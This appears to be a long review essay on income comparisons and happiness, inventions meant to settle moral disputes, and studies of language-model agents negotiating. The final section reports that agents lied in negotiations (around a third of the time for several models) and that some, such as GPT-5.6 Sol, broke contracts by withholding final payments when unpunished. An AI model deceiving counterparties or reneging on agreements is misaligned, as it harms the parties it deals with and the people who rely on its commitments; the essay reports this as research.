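Grolleau and Saïd (2008) repeated the approach in France in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, with mostly consistent results. A later survey by Solnick suggested that Americans want to be what the University of Vermont called "just ahead of the Joneses".

No respondent had to live in the world they picked. Someone may choose the lower salary to express dislike for inequality, or may find it hard to imagine being poor on $100,000. The replications use the same kind of question, so they would share any bias this causes.

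### When people learn what others earn

Data on real pay provide a check on the surveys. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) found that professional athletes paid below the average performed worse as the gap grew, especially if they were better integrated. This evidence is suggestive at best, because clubs may have paid some athletes less after noticing that they were declining for other reasons.

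In *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card, Alexandre Mas and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids this problem. A newspaper had put the salaries of all California state employees online. The researchers told a random selection of University of California staff about the website, then surveyed them along with staff they had not told. Among staff paid less than the median for their unit and occupation, those told about the site were less satisfied with their jobs and more likely to look for a new one. Better-paid staff who were told were no more satisfied. Telling people about the site therefore lowered total satisfaction in the workplace without changing anyone's salary.

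A similar test occurred across Norway in 2001, when tax records became easy to search online. Ricardo Perez-Truglia, in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020), used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to show that this widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29% and the life satisfaction gap by 21%. Here too, incomes stayed the same but became easier to compare.

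Both studies provide much stronger evidence than hypothetical choices do that comparisons affect how people feel. They provide less evidence about conflict, because the Californians thought about changing jobs, which is a peaceful response, and neither study measured whether anyone became less willing to compromise.

### Does national growth make people happier?

If satisfaction depended only on comparisons with others, a country's economy could grow for decades without its people becoming more satisfied. Richard Easterlin argued in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974) that this happens. Richer people in a country tend to be happier than poorer ones, but he found little sign that average happiness rose as the United States got richer. The usual explanations are that people compare themselves with neighbours who are also getting richer, and that they get used to what they have.

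Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), with data on many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied, and that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income about as steeply between countries as within them. They also found that satisfaction tends to rise as a country's economy grows, although the United States remained an exception. They attributed Japan's flat record largely to changes in the wording of the survey questions.

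Easterlin and colleagues answered in *The Happiness-Income Paradox Revisited* (2010) that such studies confuse booms and recessions with long-run growth. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so it correlates with income over a few years, but they found no significant relationship over ten years or more. In China, their most striking case, income per person roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2010, while life satisfaction fell and then only partly recovered. Easterlin blamed the fall on the loss of secure jobs and of the welfare that came with them. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor defended the same conclusion with newer data in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020).

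The dispute has lasted partly because the effect is small. Stevenson and Wolfers's estimates imply that satisfaction rises by about 0.35 standard deviations for each unit of log income. At 2% growth a year, a country's average would rise by 0.14 standard deviations in 20 years, or a bit more than a quarter of a point on a typical ten-point scale. A change in unemployment or in the order of the survey questions could hide a rise of that size or produce a false one.

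Equal slopes within and between countries would mean that θ is close to 0, while a completely flat long-run trend would mean that it is close to 1, unless people simply get used to higher incomes. The hypothetical choices at Harvard and the Norwegian evidence both suggest a value in between. In Norway, comparisons explained only part of the link between income and happiness. Growth most plausibly makes people more satisfied, but by less than the gap in satisfaction between rich and poor neighbours would suggest.

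In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that Americans' day-to-day happiness keeps rising with the logarithm of income well beyond $100,000 a year, except among the unhappiest fifth or so, whose happiness levels off. The study compares people at one time, so it can't show what happens when everyone gets richer together. Eric Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 3,000 people in small-scale societies with very little money and found average life satisfaction similar to that of much wealthier countries, so people can evidently be content without growth.

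Drexler hopes that very rich parties will stop caring about their exact share. If happiness is any guide to what people want, the American result suggests that the desire for more money does not level off at the incomes studied so far.

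## Inventions that were meant to settle moral disputes

Some philosophers think new technology could settle moral disputes by letting people do two things that they previously had to choose between.

### Changing the circumstances instead of the rules

In the 1980 paper *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*, the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that two obligations can conflict without either being mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains that Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could always obey all of them. For example, a defence lawyer has to keep a client's secrets and also has to tell the court if the client lies under oath. These duties are consistent because they would never clash in a world where clients didn't lie. They can still clash in this world, so Marcus added a further duty to arrange our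 lives and institutions so that we can meet all our obligations together.

*Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel, 2012) argues that engineers can do some of this arranging. In one of its examples, your new neighbours invite you to a party. You feel you ought to go, but you have a baby to look after and no babysitter. A baby monitor lets you do both, whereas in ancient Greece you would have had to choose.

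The term "moral overload" comes from the economist Timur Kuran. A person is morally overloaded when each of their values sets a minimum and no available option meets all the minimums. Suppose a village council wants at least 30 units of grain and also wants to leave at least 80% of the river's water flowing. Its only options are a dam, which would yield 40 units but leave only 50% of the flow, and a small channel, which would leave 90% but yield only 20 units. The council is overloaded because neither option meets both minimums. If an engineer then designs sprinklers that yield 32 units and leave 85% of the flow, the council can meet both and is no longer overloaded.

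The dam fails no matter how much grain it produces, because a surplus of one value doesn't make up for a shortfall in another. With the sprinklers, nobody has to accept less than their minimum, so a similar invention might help even in a dispute over a sacred value, where offering money can backfire.

Van den Hoven and colleagues also think that moral conflict drives invention. People who have had to neglect an obligation are left with guilt or regret, which philosophers call moral residue, and so have a reason to avoid the same choice in future. Philosophers dispute whether guilt is appropriate when someone has done the best they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic, and who will regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. The dispute matters little for the argument about technology, because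 the medic has a strong reason to want more anaesthetic whether or not she feels guilty.

Van den Hoven and colleagues offer thin historical evidence. They credit Germany's advanced environmental technology to the influence of the Green Party in the 1960s, but the party was only founded in 1980. They define success more carefully, counting an innovation as moral progress if it improves on every value that matters in the situation. Modern farming produces more grain per hectare than older methods but less per unit of energy, so it does not clearly meet this standard. They also warn against technical solutions to social problems, such as trying to end hunger by growing more food when the problem is how food, land and income are distributed.

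New technology can create dilemmas too. Nuclear power reduces greenhouse gas emissions but leaves waste that will be dangerous for thousands of years. Prenatal tests force parents to make a decision that earlier parents never faced. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that some dilemmas could have been avoided by better decisions earlier, such as not cutting healthcare budgets, in which case no invention was needed. *What Do We Have to Lose* considers the worry that people who never have to struggle with moral choices will stop making moral progress.

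A more basic difficulty is that the council sets both minimums itself and would be glad to meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes dilemmas within one person from conflicts between people, and most public disputes are between people. In these disputes, each side sets its own minimum and can raise it once the invention arrives. An invention can also strengthen one side's case, because people often defend a disputed practice by arguing that it is the only way to get something valuable. Once there is another way, that defence is weaker, and opponents can use the supposed compromise to argue for a ban.

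### Stem cells without embryos

In 1998, the biologist James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin grew the first lines of human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The cells came from embryos left over from fertility treatment, and taking them destroyed the embryos. Supporters hoped the research would lead to treatments for serious diseases. Many opponents thought that destroying an embryo was killing a human being. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, and in July 2006 he vetoed a bill that would have relaxed the limit.

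A month later, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka reported in the journal *Cell* that they had made cells very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes to ordinary mouse cells. In November 2007, Yamanaka's group and Thomson's group separately announced that they had done the same with human cells. Nobody has to destroy an embryo to make these induced pluripotent stem cells. Yamanaka told the *New York Times* that year that seeing an embryo under a microscope had reminded him of his daughters and made him want to find another way. This is the kind of motive Van den Hoven and colleagues have in mind.

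Within days, the columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote in the *Washington Post* that the embryonic stem cell debate was over and that Bush had been right. Thomson and Alan Leshner, who headed the American Association for the Advancement of Science, replied in the same newspaper that work on embryonic cells had made the discovery possible and should continue. They also had practical reasons, since Yamanaka's method included a gene that can cause cancer and scientists needed embryonic cells as a comparison to judge the new ones.

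President Obama lifted Bush's limit on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in March 2009, and research on both embryonic and induced pluripotent stem cells continued. In April 2025, *Nature* published two small trials of Parkinson's treatments together, one using cells derived from embryonic stem cells and the other using cells derived from induced ones.

When a laboratory switched to the new cells, both sides got some of what they wanted, because most researchers wanted versatile cells, not embryos as such, and opponents wanted scientists to leave embryos alone. Researchers would have lost something only if the government had required the switch, since they would then have had to abandon embryonic lines they had studied for years. The dispute seems to have become less prominent in American politics after 2009, but the change of president may have contributed as much as the new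 cells.

The same techniques then raised questions that few people were asking in 2007. In 2021, José Polo's group in Australia reprogrammed human skin cells into structures resembling an embryo about five days old. In 2023, Jacob Hanna's group in Israel used stem cells to build models resembling a human embryo at 14 days, which many countries had long treated as the limit for growing real embryos in a laboratory. The models contain no egg or sperm, and researchers value them partly because they reduce the need for real embryos. But the more closely a model resembles an embryo, the harder it is to accept for someone who objects to destroying embryos. In 2025, the International Society for Stem Cell Research told scientists not to grow such models to the point where they might be able to survive.

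The disagreement is now partly over what an embryo is. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) describes a similar case, "brain death", whose moral implications became clear only as new medical technology developed. If people have to redefine a concept after each invention, they can't settle in advance whether the invention is compatible with it.

Stem cells can also become eggs and sperm. In 2023, Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan reported the birth of mice with two fathers, after turning cells from male mice into stem cells and then into eggs. In humans, this could help infertile couples and same-sex couples have children genetically related to both partners. It could also end the shortage of eggs that now limits how many embryos anyone can create, test and discard. Opponents of embryo destruction would then have the same objection on a larger scale, and people who worry about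 parents selecting their children's traits would have a reason to object even if they never minded embryo research.

### Meat without slaughter

Winston Churchill predicted in 1931 that people would one day grow a chicken's breast or wing without the rest of the bird (Flynn, 2026, *Sunday Edition*). Producers of cultivated meat take a few cells from a living animal and grow them into food. According to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026), Mark Post of Maastricht University unveiled the first burger of this kind in 2013, after two years of work at a cost of €250,000. Investors were attracted by what the *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week, called "a carnivorous diet stripped of its moral baggage".

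Mark Post's 2013 cultured burger was not quite meat without killing, because he had grown the cells in serum from the blood of unborn calves. Companies have since worked to replace the serum. If they succeed, the product should in principle suit both people who oppose killing animals and people who want to eat meat. But this description of the dispute leaves out farmers, who earn their living from the animals.

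In May 2024, Florida became the first US state to ban cultivated meat. Alabama, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas followed, as WUSF's *Federal appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026) reports. Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy* adds that Mississippi's lawmakers voted unanimously for penalties of up to $500 and three months in jail, while Texas adopted a two-year moratorium in September 2025. South Dakota's temporary ban in 2026 raised the number of states that restrict making or selling cultivated meat to eight, according to RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States*. In the same year, Mississippi became the first state to ban cultivated dairy products. Italy's parliament banned cultivated meat in November 2023, and the government presented the law as a defence of Italian farmers and food traditions.

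Legal challenges to the bans have had mixed results. Upside Foods, a California company, argued that federal approval of its chicken should override Florida's ban. A federal appeals court disagreed in March 2026 because the ban doesn't regulate the company's ingredients, premises or operations (Pork Business' *Florida Successfully Defends Lab-Grown Meat Ban in Court*). Florida's success will probably encourage other states, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026). Companies challenging the Texas ban argue instead that it unlawfully protects local producers from competitors in other states. A judge allowed that claim to proceed in January 2026, according to Institute for Justice's *Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban* (2026), which comes from the companies' lawyers.

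Lawmakers gave several reasons for the bans. The Institute for Justice reports that a leading sponsor in Texas said on the House floor that "the goal of this bill is to protect our agriculture industry". Supporters in Florida said nobody had proved lab-grown meat safe. According to WUSF, Governor Ron DeSantis said when he signed the Florida law that the state was resisting a "global elite" that wanted to make everyone eat insects and lab-grown meat.

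DeSantis objected to a future in which people would have no choice, although the law he signed removed a choice. His fear has some basis, since some supporters of cultivated meat hope it will end animal farming, and a ban on slaughter would be much easier to pass if voters could buy cheap meat that didn't require it. Ranchers are in a similar position to a declining state that attacks before its rival grows stronger. They might accept cultivated meat as one option among many, but its supporters can't promise that it will remain just one of several.

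Protecting farmers' incomes can't be the whole explanation, because some of the industry opposed the bans. A representative of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association told Fortune (2024) that her group opposed outright bans and was willing to compete with cultivated meat. The Meat Institute, a trade group for big meat companies, warned Alabama that its ban was probably unconstitutional. One of those companies, JBS, was developing cultivated meat. Scott-Reid (2025), in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*, also found individual ranchers who opposed the bans. For at least some politicians, cultivated meat seems to have become a symbol of outsiders telling rural people how to live.

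Nobody yet knows whether cultivated meat would settle the argument over slaughter if it were cheap and widely sold. Investment in alternative proteins peaked at more than $5 billion in 2021 and has since dried up. The Week attributes the decline to high costs, slow regulation, sceptical consumers and the difficulty of producing at scale. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (November 2026) lists safety, consumer trust and halal compliance as the main remaining hurdles. Halal compliance matters because a product designed to satisfy people who object to slaughter must also satisfy people with religious rules about how an animal should die.

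### Artificial wombs and abortion

An abortion ends both a pregnancy and the life of the fetus. If doctors could move the fetus to an artificial womb, they could end the pregnancy without killing the fetus. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a woman may refuse to let a fetus use her body even if it is a person, but that this gives her no right to "secure the death of the unborn child". Peter Singer and Deane Wells suggested in *The Reproduction Revolution* (1984) that artificial wombs could therefore reconcile the two sides of the abortion debate.

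Whether artificial wombs would settle the abortion dispute depends on whether women who seek abortions are entitled only to end the pregnancy or also to the death of the fetus. In *Is There a Right to the Death of the Foetus?* (2017), Eric Mathison and Jeremy Davis rejected three possible grounds for the broader right: a right not to become a biological parent, a right to genetic privacy, and a property right in the fetus. Joona Räsänen replied in *Ectogenesis, Abortion and a Right to the Death of the Fetus* (2017) that all three hold, but that the right belongs to both genetic parents and they can only exercise it together. This would only partly help supporters of abortion rights, since it would give the man a veto that he doesn't have over an ordinary abortion.

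*Women, Ectogenesis and Ethical Theory* (1995), by the philosopher Leslie Cannold, reports interviews in which women on both sides of the abortion debate rejected artificial wombs as a solution. Both groups considered a mother responsible for what happens to her child, and neither thought she would meet that responsibility by handing the child over to a machine and then to strangers. If so, the philosophers had misidentified what each side most wanted to protect. The study was small and concerned an imaginary technology, but it is a useful check on an argument that treats bodily freedom and fetal survival as the only concerns.

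Existing artificial wombs address a different problem, the care of very premature babies. In 2017, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid, with an oxygenator connected to the umbilical cord. The lambs were at a stage comparable to a human fetus at about 23 or 24 weeks, and the researchers said they were not trying to make survival possible any earlier. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met in September 2023 to discuss how a first human trial might work.

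By contrast, about 93% of the abortions that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded in 2021 took place by 13 weeks, and about 1% at 21 weeks or later. Hanna's group has worked on early development, and in 2021 it reported growing mouse embryos outside the womb from day 5 to day 11 of a roughly 20-day pregnancy. Even if engineers could support human development through the stages in between, a woman who could have taken pills early in pregnancy might need surgery instead. Someone would also have to pay for the artificial wombs and raise the children, and the CDC counted about 626,000 abortions in 2021.

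Supporters of abortion rights also have reason to worry about legal limits on abortion. Some US states allow abortion until the fetus could survive outside the womb. If artificial wombs made survival possible earlier, courts or legislators could move the limit earlier too, even for women who didn't want to use the technology. Artificial wombs would also weaken the argument that abortion is the only way to end an unwanted pregnancy, much as Krauthammer thought the argument for embryo research was weaker after 2007. Opponents of abortion may not support the technology either. The Catholic Church rejected artificial wombs in 1987, in *Donum Vitae*, as contrary to the dignity of the embryo.

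### What three cases can show

Histories like these help us discover mechanisms and surprises. Someone who considered only researchers and embryos in 2007 would not have foreseen the arguments over mice with two fathers. A jail term for selling cultivated chicken would have been just as hard to predict by considering only vegetarians and meat eaters.

These three cases are poor evidence of how often inventions settle moral disputes, since they are well known because people are still arguing about them. If an invention ends a dispute completely, people may forget there was one. Nobody campaigns against baby monitors, for example. The sample therefore probably leaves out many successes. It also leaves out inventions that never worked well enough to attract attention.

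We also cannot learn from a history what would have happened without the invention. Obama might well have lifted the limit on stem cell funding in 2009 if Yamanaka had never made his discovery, and Florida's politicians might have found another symbol if nobody had tried to grow meat.

Of the three inventions, induced stem cells probably did the most to ease the dispute they were meant to settle. One possible reason is that scientists could adopt them without threatening anyone's livelihood or requiring anyone to have surgery. Another is that they worked well within a few years, while cultivated meat remained expensive and the artificial wombs tested on lambs could not have replaced an early pregnancy. Three cases are too few to tell which difference mattered more.

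## AI agents as negotiators: simulations and real trades

Negotiators often miss good deals that are already available, so a better way to search might help them more than another invention. The students who planned a class trip could not compare every possible package, but a computer that knew what both sides wanted could do it in a moment. AI negotiators usually start without this knowledge and have to get it by talking. Most of them now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses such agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

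### A contract with two terms

Liang and Xu tested whether more capable models make better deals. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen. In each negotiation, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Customers want 80 units on average in some negotiations and 40 in others, and only the buyer knows which. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree.

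The payment only moves money from one side to the other, so the joint profit depends on the quantity. An unsold unit and a missed sale each cost the two sides $30, which makes average demand the best quantity. The joint profit at that quantity is about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. Seller agents that made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between average demand in the two cases. Settling for 60 would have produced 83% of the best joint profit if demand was high and 62% if it was low. The agents therefore had good reason to keep negotiating, but only a change in quantity could raise their joint profit.

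The table covers 2,160 of the negotiations, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Tier | Models | Average rounds | Share of the best joint profit | Same, after a penalty for delay | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
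| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

More capable models found more of the joint profit. Liang and Xu had told every agent to reject contracts on which it could expect to lose money. The more capable models almost never accepted such contracts, while baseline models did almost one time in five.

Two old models account for most of the gap. GPT-4o-mini reached 84.6% of the best joint profit and made loss-making deals 36.2% of the time, while Qwen2.5-14B reached 89.8% and made them 20.0% of the time. The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 98.7%, about the same as the flagships, and made loss-making deals only 2.9% of the time. Unlike the other two, it can reason step by step before it answers, as can all the mid-tier and flagship models. The results therefore suggest that extra capability adds little on this task once a model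 can do the sums reliably.

The flagships' advantage disappears if delay is heavily penalized, because they bargained for longer. Liang and Xu told the agents that a side would lose between 10% and 60% of the deal's remaining value with each extra round. But a round between two AI agents takes seconds, so in practice an extra one usually loses them almost nothing, and Liang and Xu treat the penalty as a stress test.

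### Who gets the profit

The agents' division of the profit depended most on how patient each side was supposed to be. In theory, a patient buyer facing an impatient seller should get about 91% of the profit, and an impatient buyer facing a patient seller about 13%. The buyers actually got 71% and 40%. All nine models divided the profit more evenly than the theory predicts.

Liang and Xu report that their main experimental factors account for only about 15% of the variation in the division. Patience explains 90% of that portion, and the capability tier explains 8%. Some of the remaining variation comes from which company made the model. When both sides used the same model, buyers got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

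The next table shows the buyer's share for every pairing of the three flagships. Liang and Xu state every figure directly except the one for GPT-5.2 selling to Qwen3-Max, which follows from the averages they report.

| Seller's model | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | Buyer uses Gemini 3 Pro | Buyer uses Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

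Liang and Xu conclude that Gemini is the strongest of the three against other companies' models, because it averaged 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. But each model's average comes from a different set of opponents. In the mixed pairings, half of Gemini's purchases were from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, and Qwen could not buy from itself. Against any given seller, Qwen did better as a buyer than Gemini, although some gaps are small. As a seller, Qwen did far worse than either rival. Qwen seems to favour the buyer whichever side it represents, so these models can't be ranked on a single scale of bargaining skill. Liang and Xu don't know what in the companies' training methods produces the differences.

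When price is the only issue, the parties have no joint gain to discover, so a better agent can only close more deals or take a larger share. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models haggle with a simulated partner with programmed behaviour. Twelve closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but their share of the gain ranged from 52% to 69%. GPT-4o-mini closed about half of the possible deals and won 19% of the gain. A crude rule that always conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit won 39%.

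Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents extra information about their partner's limit, urgency and attitude. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 accurate odds closed only 1% of the gap between it and a near-perfect strategy, while giving it the actual facts closed the whole gap. The model gained almost nothing from probabilities, which are what real negotiators mostly have to work with.

### Contracts with more terms

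Agents miss much more of the possible joint gain when a contract has several terms to trade. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) built AgenticPay, a test with 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Besides the price, the agents negotiate terms such as delivery times and return policies, and neither side knows how much the other cares about each. All five models tested reached agreement easily, running out of time in at most 8.2% of tasks, but on average their deals captured only 57% to 67% of the possible joint gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 5% of the Pareto frontier most often, in 21.2% of its deals, and many of those were lopsided.

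Compromise is a poor strategy on these tasks. Suppose each day of faster delivery is worth $3 to the buyer and costs the seller $2. Each day saved then adds $1 to the joint gain, so the best contract has the fastest delivery on offer and a price that covers the seller's added cost. Meeting halfway on delivery gives up half of that gain. The same is true of every term in the test that can vary by degrees, because each side values every additional unit the same as the last.

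Scores also fell when Liu and colleagues added more buyers or sellers. This is partly because the test compares each deal with the best one any pair could have made, so agents must find the right partner as well as the right terms.

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found even fewer efficient deals. Pairs of agents negotiated five issues with five possible settlements each, which makes 3,125 possible packages. They agreed in 154 of 160 negotiations, but only one of those deals (0.7%) was on the Pareto frontier. On one issue, both sides wanted the same settlement, yet the agents missed it 76.6% of the time.

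Exact efficiency is a demanding standard, so Li and colleagues also calculated how well the agents would have done by picking at random from the packages both sides would accept.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best settlement on the compatible issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |

Talking brought the agents a little more joint value than a random choice would have, but it did not help them notice that they agreed about something. Human negotiators with a fixed-pie belief also overlook such agreement. Li and colleagues do not name the two model families they used, so their result can't be compared with results for known models, and the models they tested may have been weak.

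Li and colleagues looked for the cause. After a negotiation, an agent could name its partner's top priority 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They also showed the same transcripts to a model with priorities of its own. It was right 67% of the time when its priorities matched those of the negotiator it was judging, and 52% when they were reversed. Because the transcripts were identical, the model's answers must have been partly biased toward its own priorities.

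Lying does not seem to be the main problem. Agents allowed to misrepresent their priorities lost 21.6% of the joint value, compared with 19.5% for agents told to be honest, a difference that could be due to chance. But agents do lie. *PieArena* (2026) reports that the best agents negotiate at the level of MBA students. It measured lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much lower rates for xAI's models.

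*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents negotiate better when they are told what the other side wants. Pairs of agents, both using the model Qwen3-235B, negotiated the sale of a car on ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each side's score below runs from 0, where it would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

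| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. With 100 negotiations in each row, the buyer's gain is probably not due to chance, but the seller's loss and the rise in failed talks could be. The agents' written reasoning showed that they had understood the lists. Sellers used the lists to work out what the buyer wanted, then conceded it without asking for much in return. Those who conceded on the car model or the interior got almost the same price as those who did not. The final price was much more closely related to the first price mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

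Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents write a plan before each offer, naming something to give and something to ask for. This explicit logrolling brought the deals no closer to the frontier, and among informed agents the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. Each proposed swap could make sense alone and still conflict with the swap the other side proposed next.

More information about preferences brought agents closer to an efficient deal, even though it did not help the side that held it. When both sides had the lists, the average distance from the frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053.

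Differences between tasks explain much of why Liang and Xu's agents look much better than the others. Their agents knew both sides' payoff formulas, lacked only one fact, and had one number to find. The other agents had to discover several hidden priorities and then exchange concessions in the right combination. The percentages also measure different things. Li and colleagues count all the points in a deal, so even a random acceptable package gets about 76% of the maximum. Liu and colleagues count only the gain over having no deal.

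People also miss a good deal of joint gain on such tasks, so these results don't show that AI agents negotiate worse than people. Companies have since released stronger models, and some of the failures may no longer occur.

### Keeping the agreement

An efficient contract is worth little if one side breaks it, but most tests stop when the agents agree. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) also had agents carry out their contracts in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. A customer and a caterer negotiate in ordinary language, then alternate between payments and deliveries for 11 weeks. In some versions, ingredient prices change, food spoils and shipments go missing. The agents ran on three models from 2026: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

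When nothing unexpected could happen, the agents wrote fairly efficient contracts, some of them on the Pareto frontier. Their contracts were much worse under uncertainty. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that were better for both sides than no deal. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better than the agents. Better contracts were possible if the agents included clauses such as "if a delivery falls short, the next payment falls too". None did until Sajja and colleagues suggested it, and the clauses they then wrote helped little.

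Sajja and colleagues next gave the agents ready-made contracts and a partner who kept to the terms as long as the agent did. This made the contracts easier to keep, but it did not make the agents more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the customer, broke the contract in 90% of games, usually by withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived. It earned about 6% more this way than an honest customer would have. Among the caterers, Claude Opus 5 broke 42% of its contracts and Gemini 3.6 Flash broke 16%.

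The agents' only instruction was to maximize their own payoff, and no court or later deal could punish them after the last week, so breaking the contract was the best way to follow it. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to break contracts first, or that they would meet the same partner again, the agents broke only 3% to 13% of contracts. A company that deploys such agents can therefore make them much more trustworthy, but it gives up some profit and has to convince its partners that it has made the change, which is the commitment problem that states face.

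Other experiments have tested whether stronger reasoning makes agents more or less cooperative, and their results conflict. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used games such as the public goods game, in which players pay into a pot that the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among them. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. Models that reasoned before answering contributed less than models that did not, and groups with more of these reasoning models earned less in total.

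In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had agents share resources such as a fishery that collapses if they take too much. Only the strongest models of the time ever sustained the resource, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54% of runs. One way to reconcile the two results is that reasoning helps an agent see its incentives, whatever they are. The agent would see that it earns more by free-riding in a public goods game, but that overfishing a shared fishery now leaves no fish for later. Both studies used models that are now old.

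### Different ideas of fairness

Two agents can both want to cooperate and still fail because they disagree about what a fair deal is. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), written before language models could negotiate well, Julian Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in agents that learned to cooperate by a fairness rule and to punish partners who broke it. The agents cooperated when they shared a rule, but when one aimed for the largest total payoff and the other for equal payoffs, each treated the other's idea of cooperation as cheating and punished it.

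Alice and Bob's server shows how a larger option space can cause this. On the original machine, the Nash solution and the egalitarian solution both give each of them 4 tasks, so agents that follow different rules would agree. After someone adds 12 units of CPU, Alice's agent might use the Nash solution and ask for 6 tasks, while Bob's agent uses the egalitarian solution and asks for 4. Together these tasks need 14 units of RAM, but the server has only 12. If neither agent lowers its request, nobody can use the upgraded server.

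Stastny and colleagues proposed agents that can accept more than one fairness rule and found that these agents cooperated much more often. But a flexible agent is easier to exploit. If Alice knows that Bob's agent will accept either rule, she has an incentive to give her own agent only the rule that favors her.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in a competition at MIT. People around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained in a round-robin tournament. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, all run on GPT-4o-mini. The later version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan. In the first version, warm agents reached more deals than cold ones, and so created and won more value overall when there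 were several issues to trade. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant agents got more.

Those findings may not carry over to newer models. Warmth helped mainly by preventing failed talks, and GPT-4o-mini fails to reach agreement unusually often. In Liang and Xu's study, all 1,440 negotiations between flagship models from different companies ended in agreement. If talks almost never fail, warmth helps less, and an agent might do better by being dominant. But if many owners therefore tell their agents to hold out, talks could start failing again.

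### Trades with real goods

In all these tests, the researchers decided what each side wanted. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) instead used real people and their possessions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. The employees' agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system, without anyone approving the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

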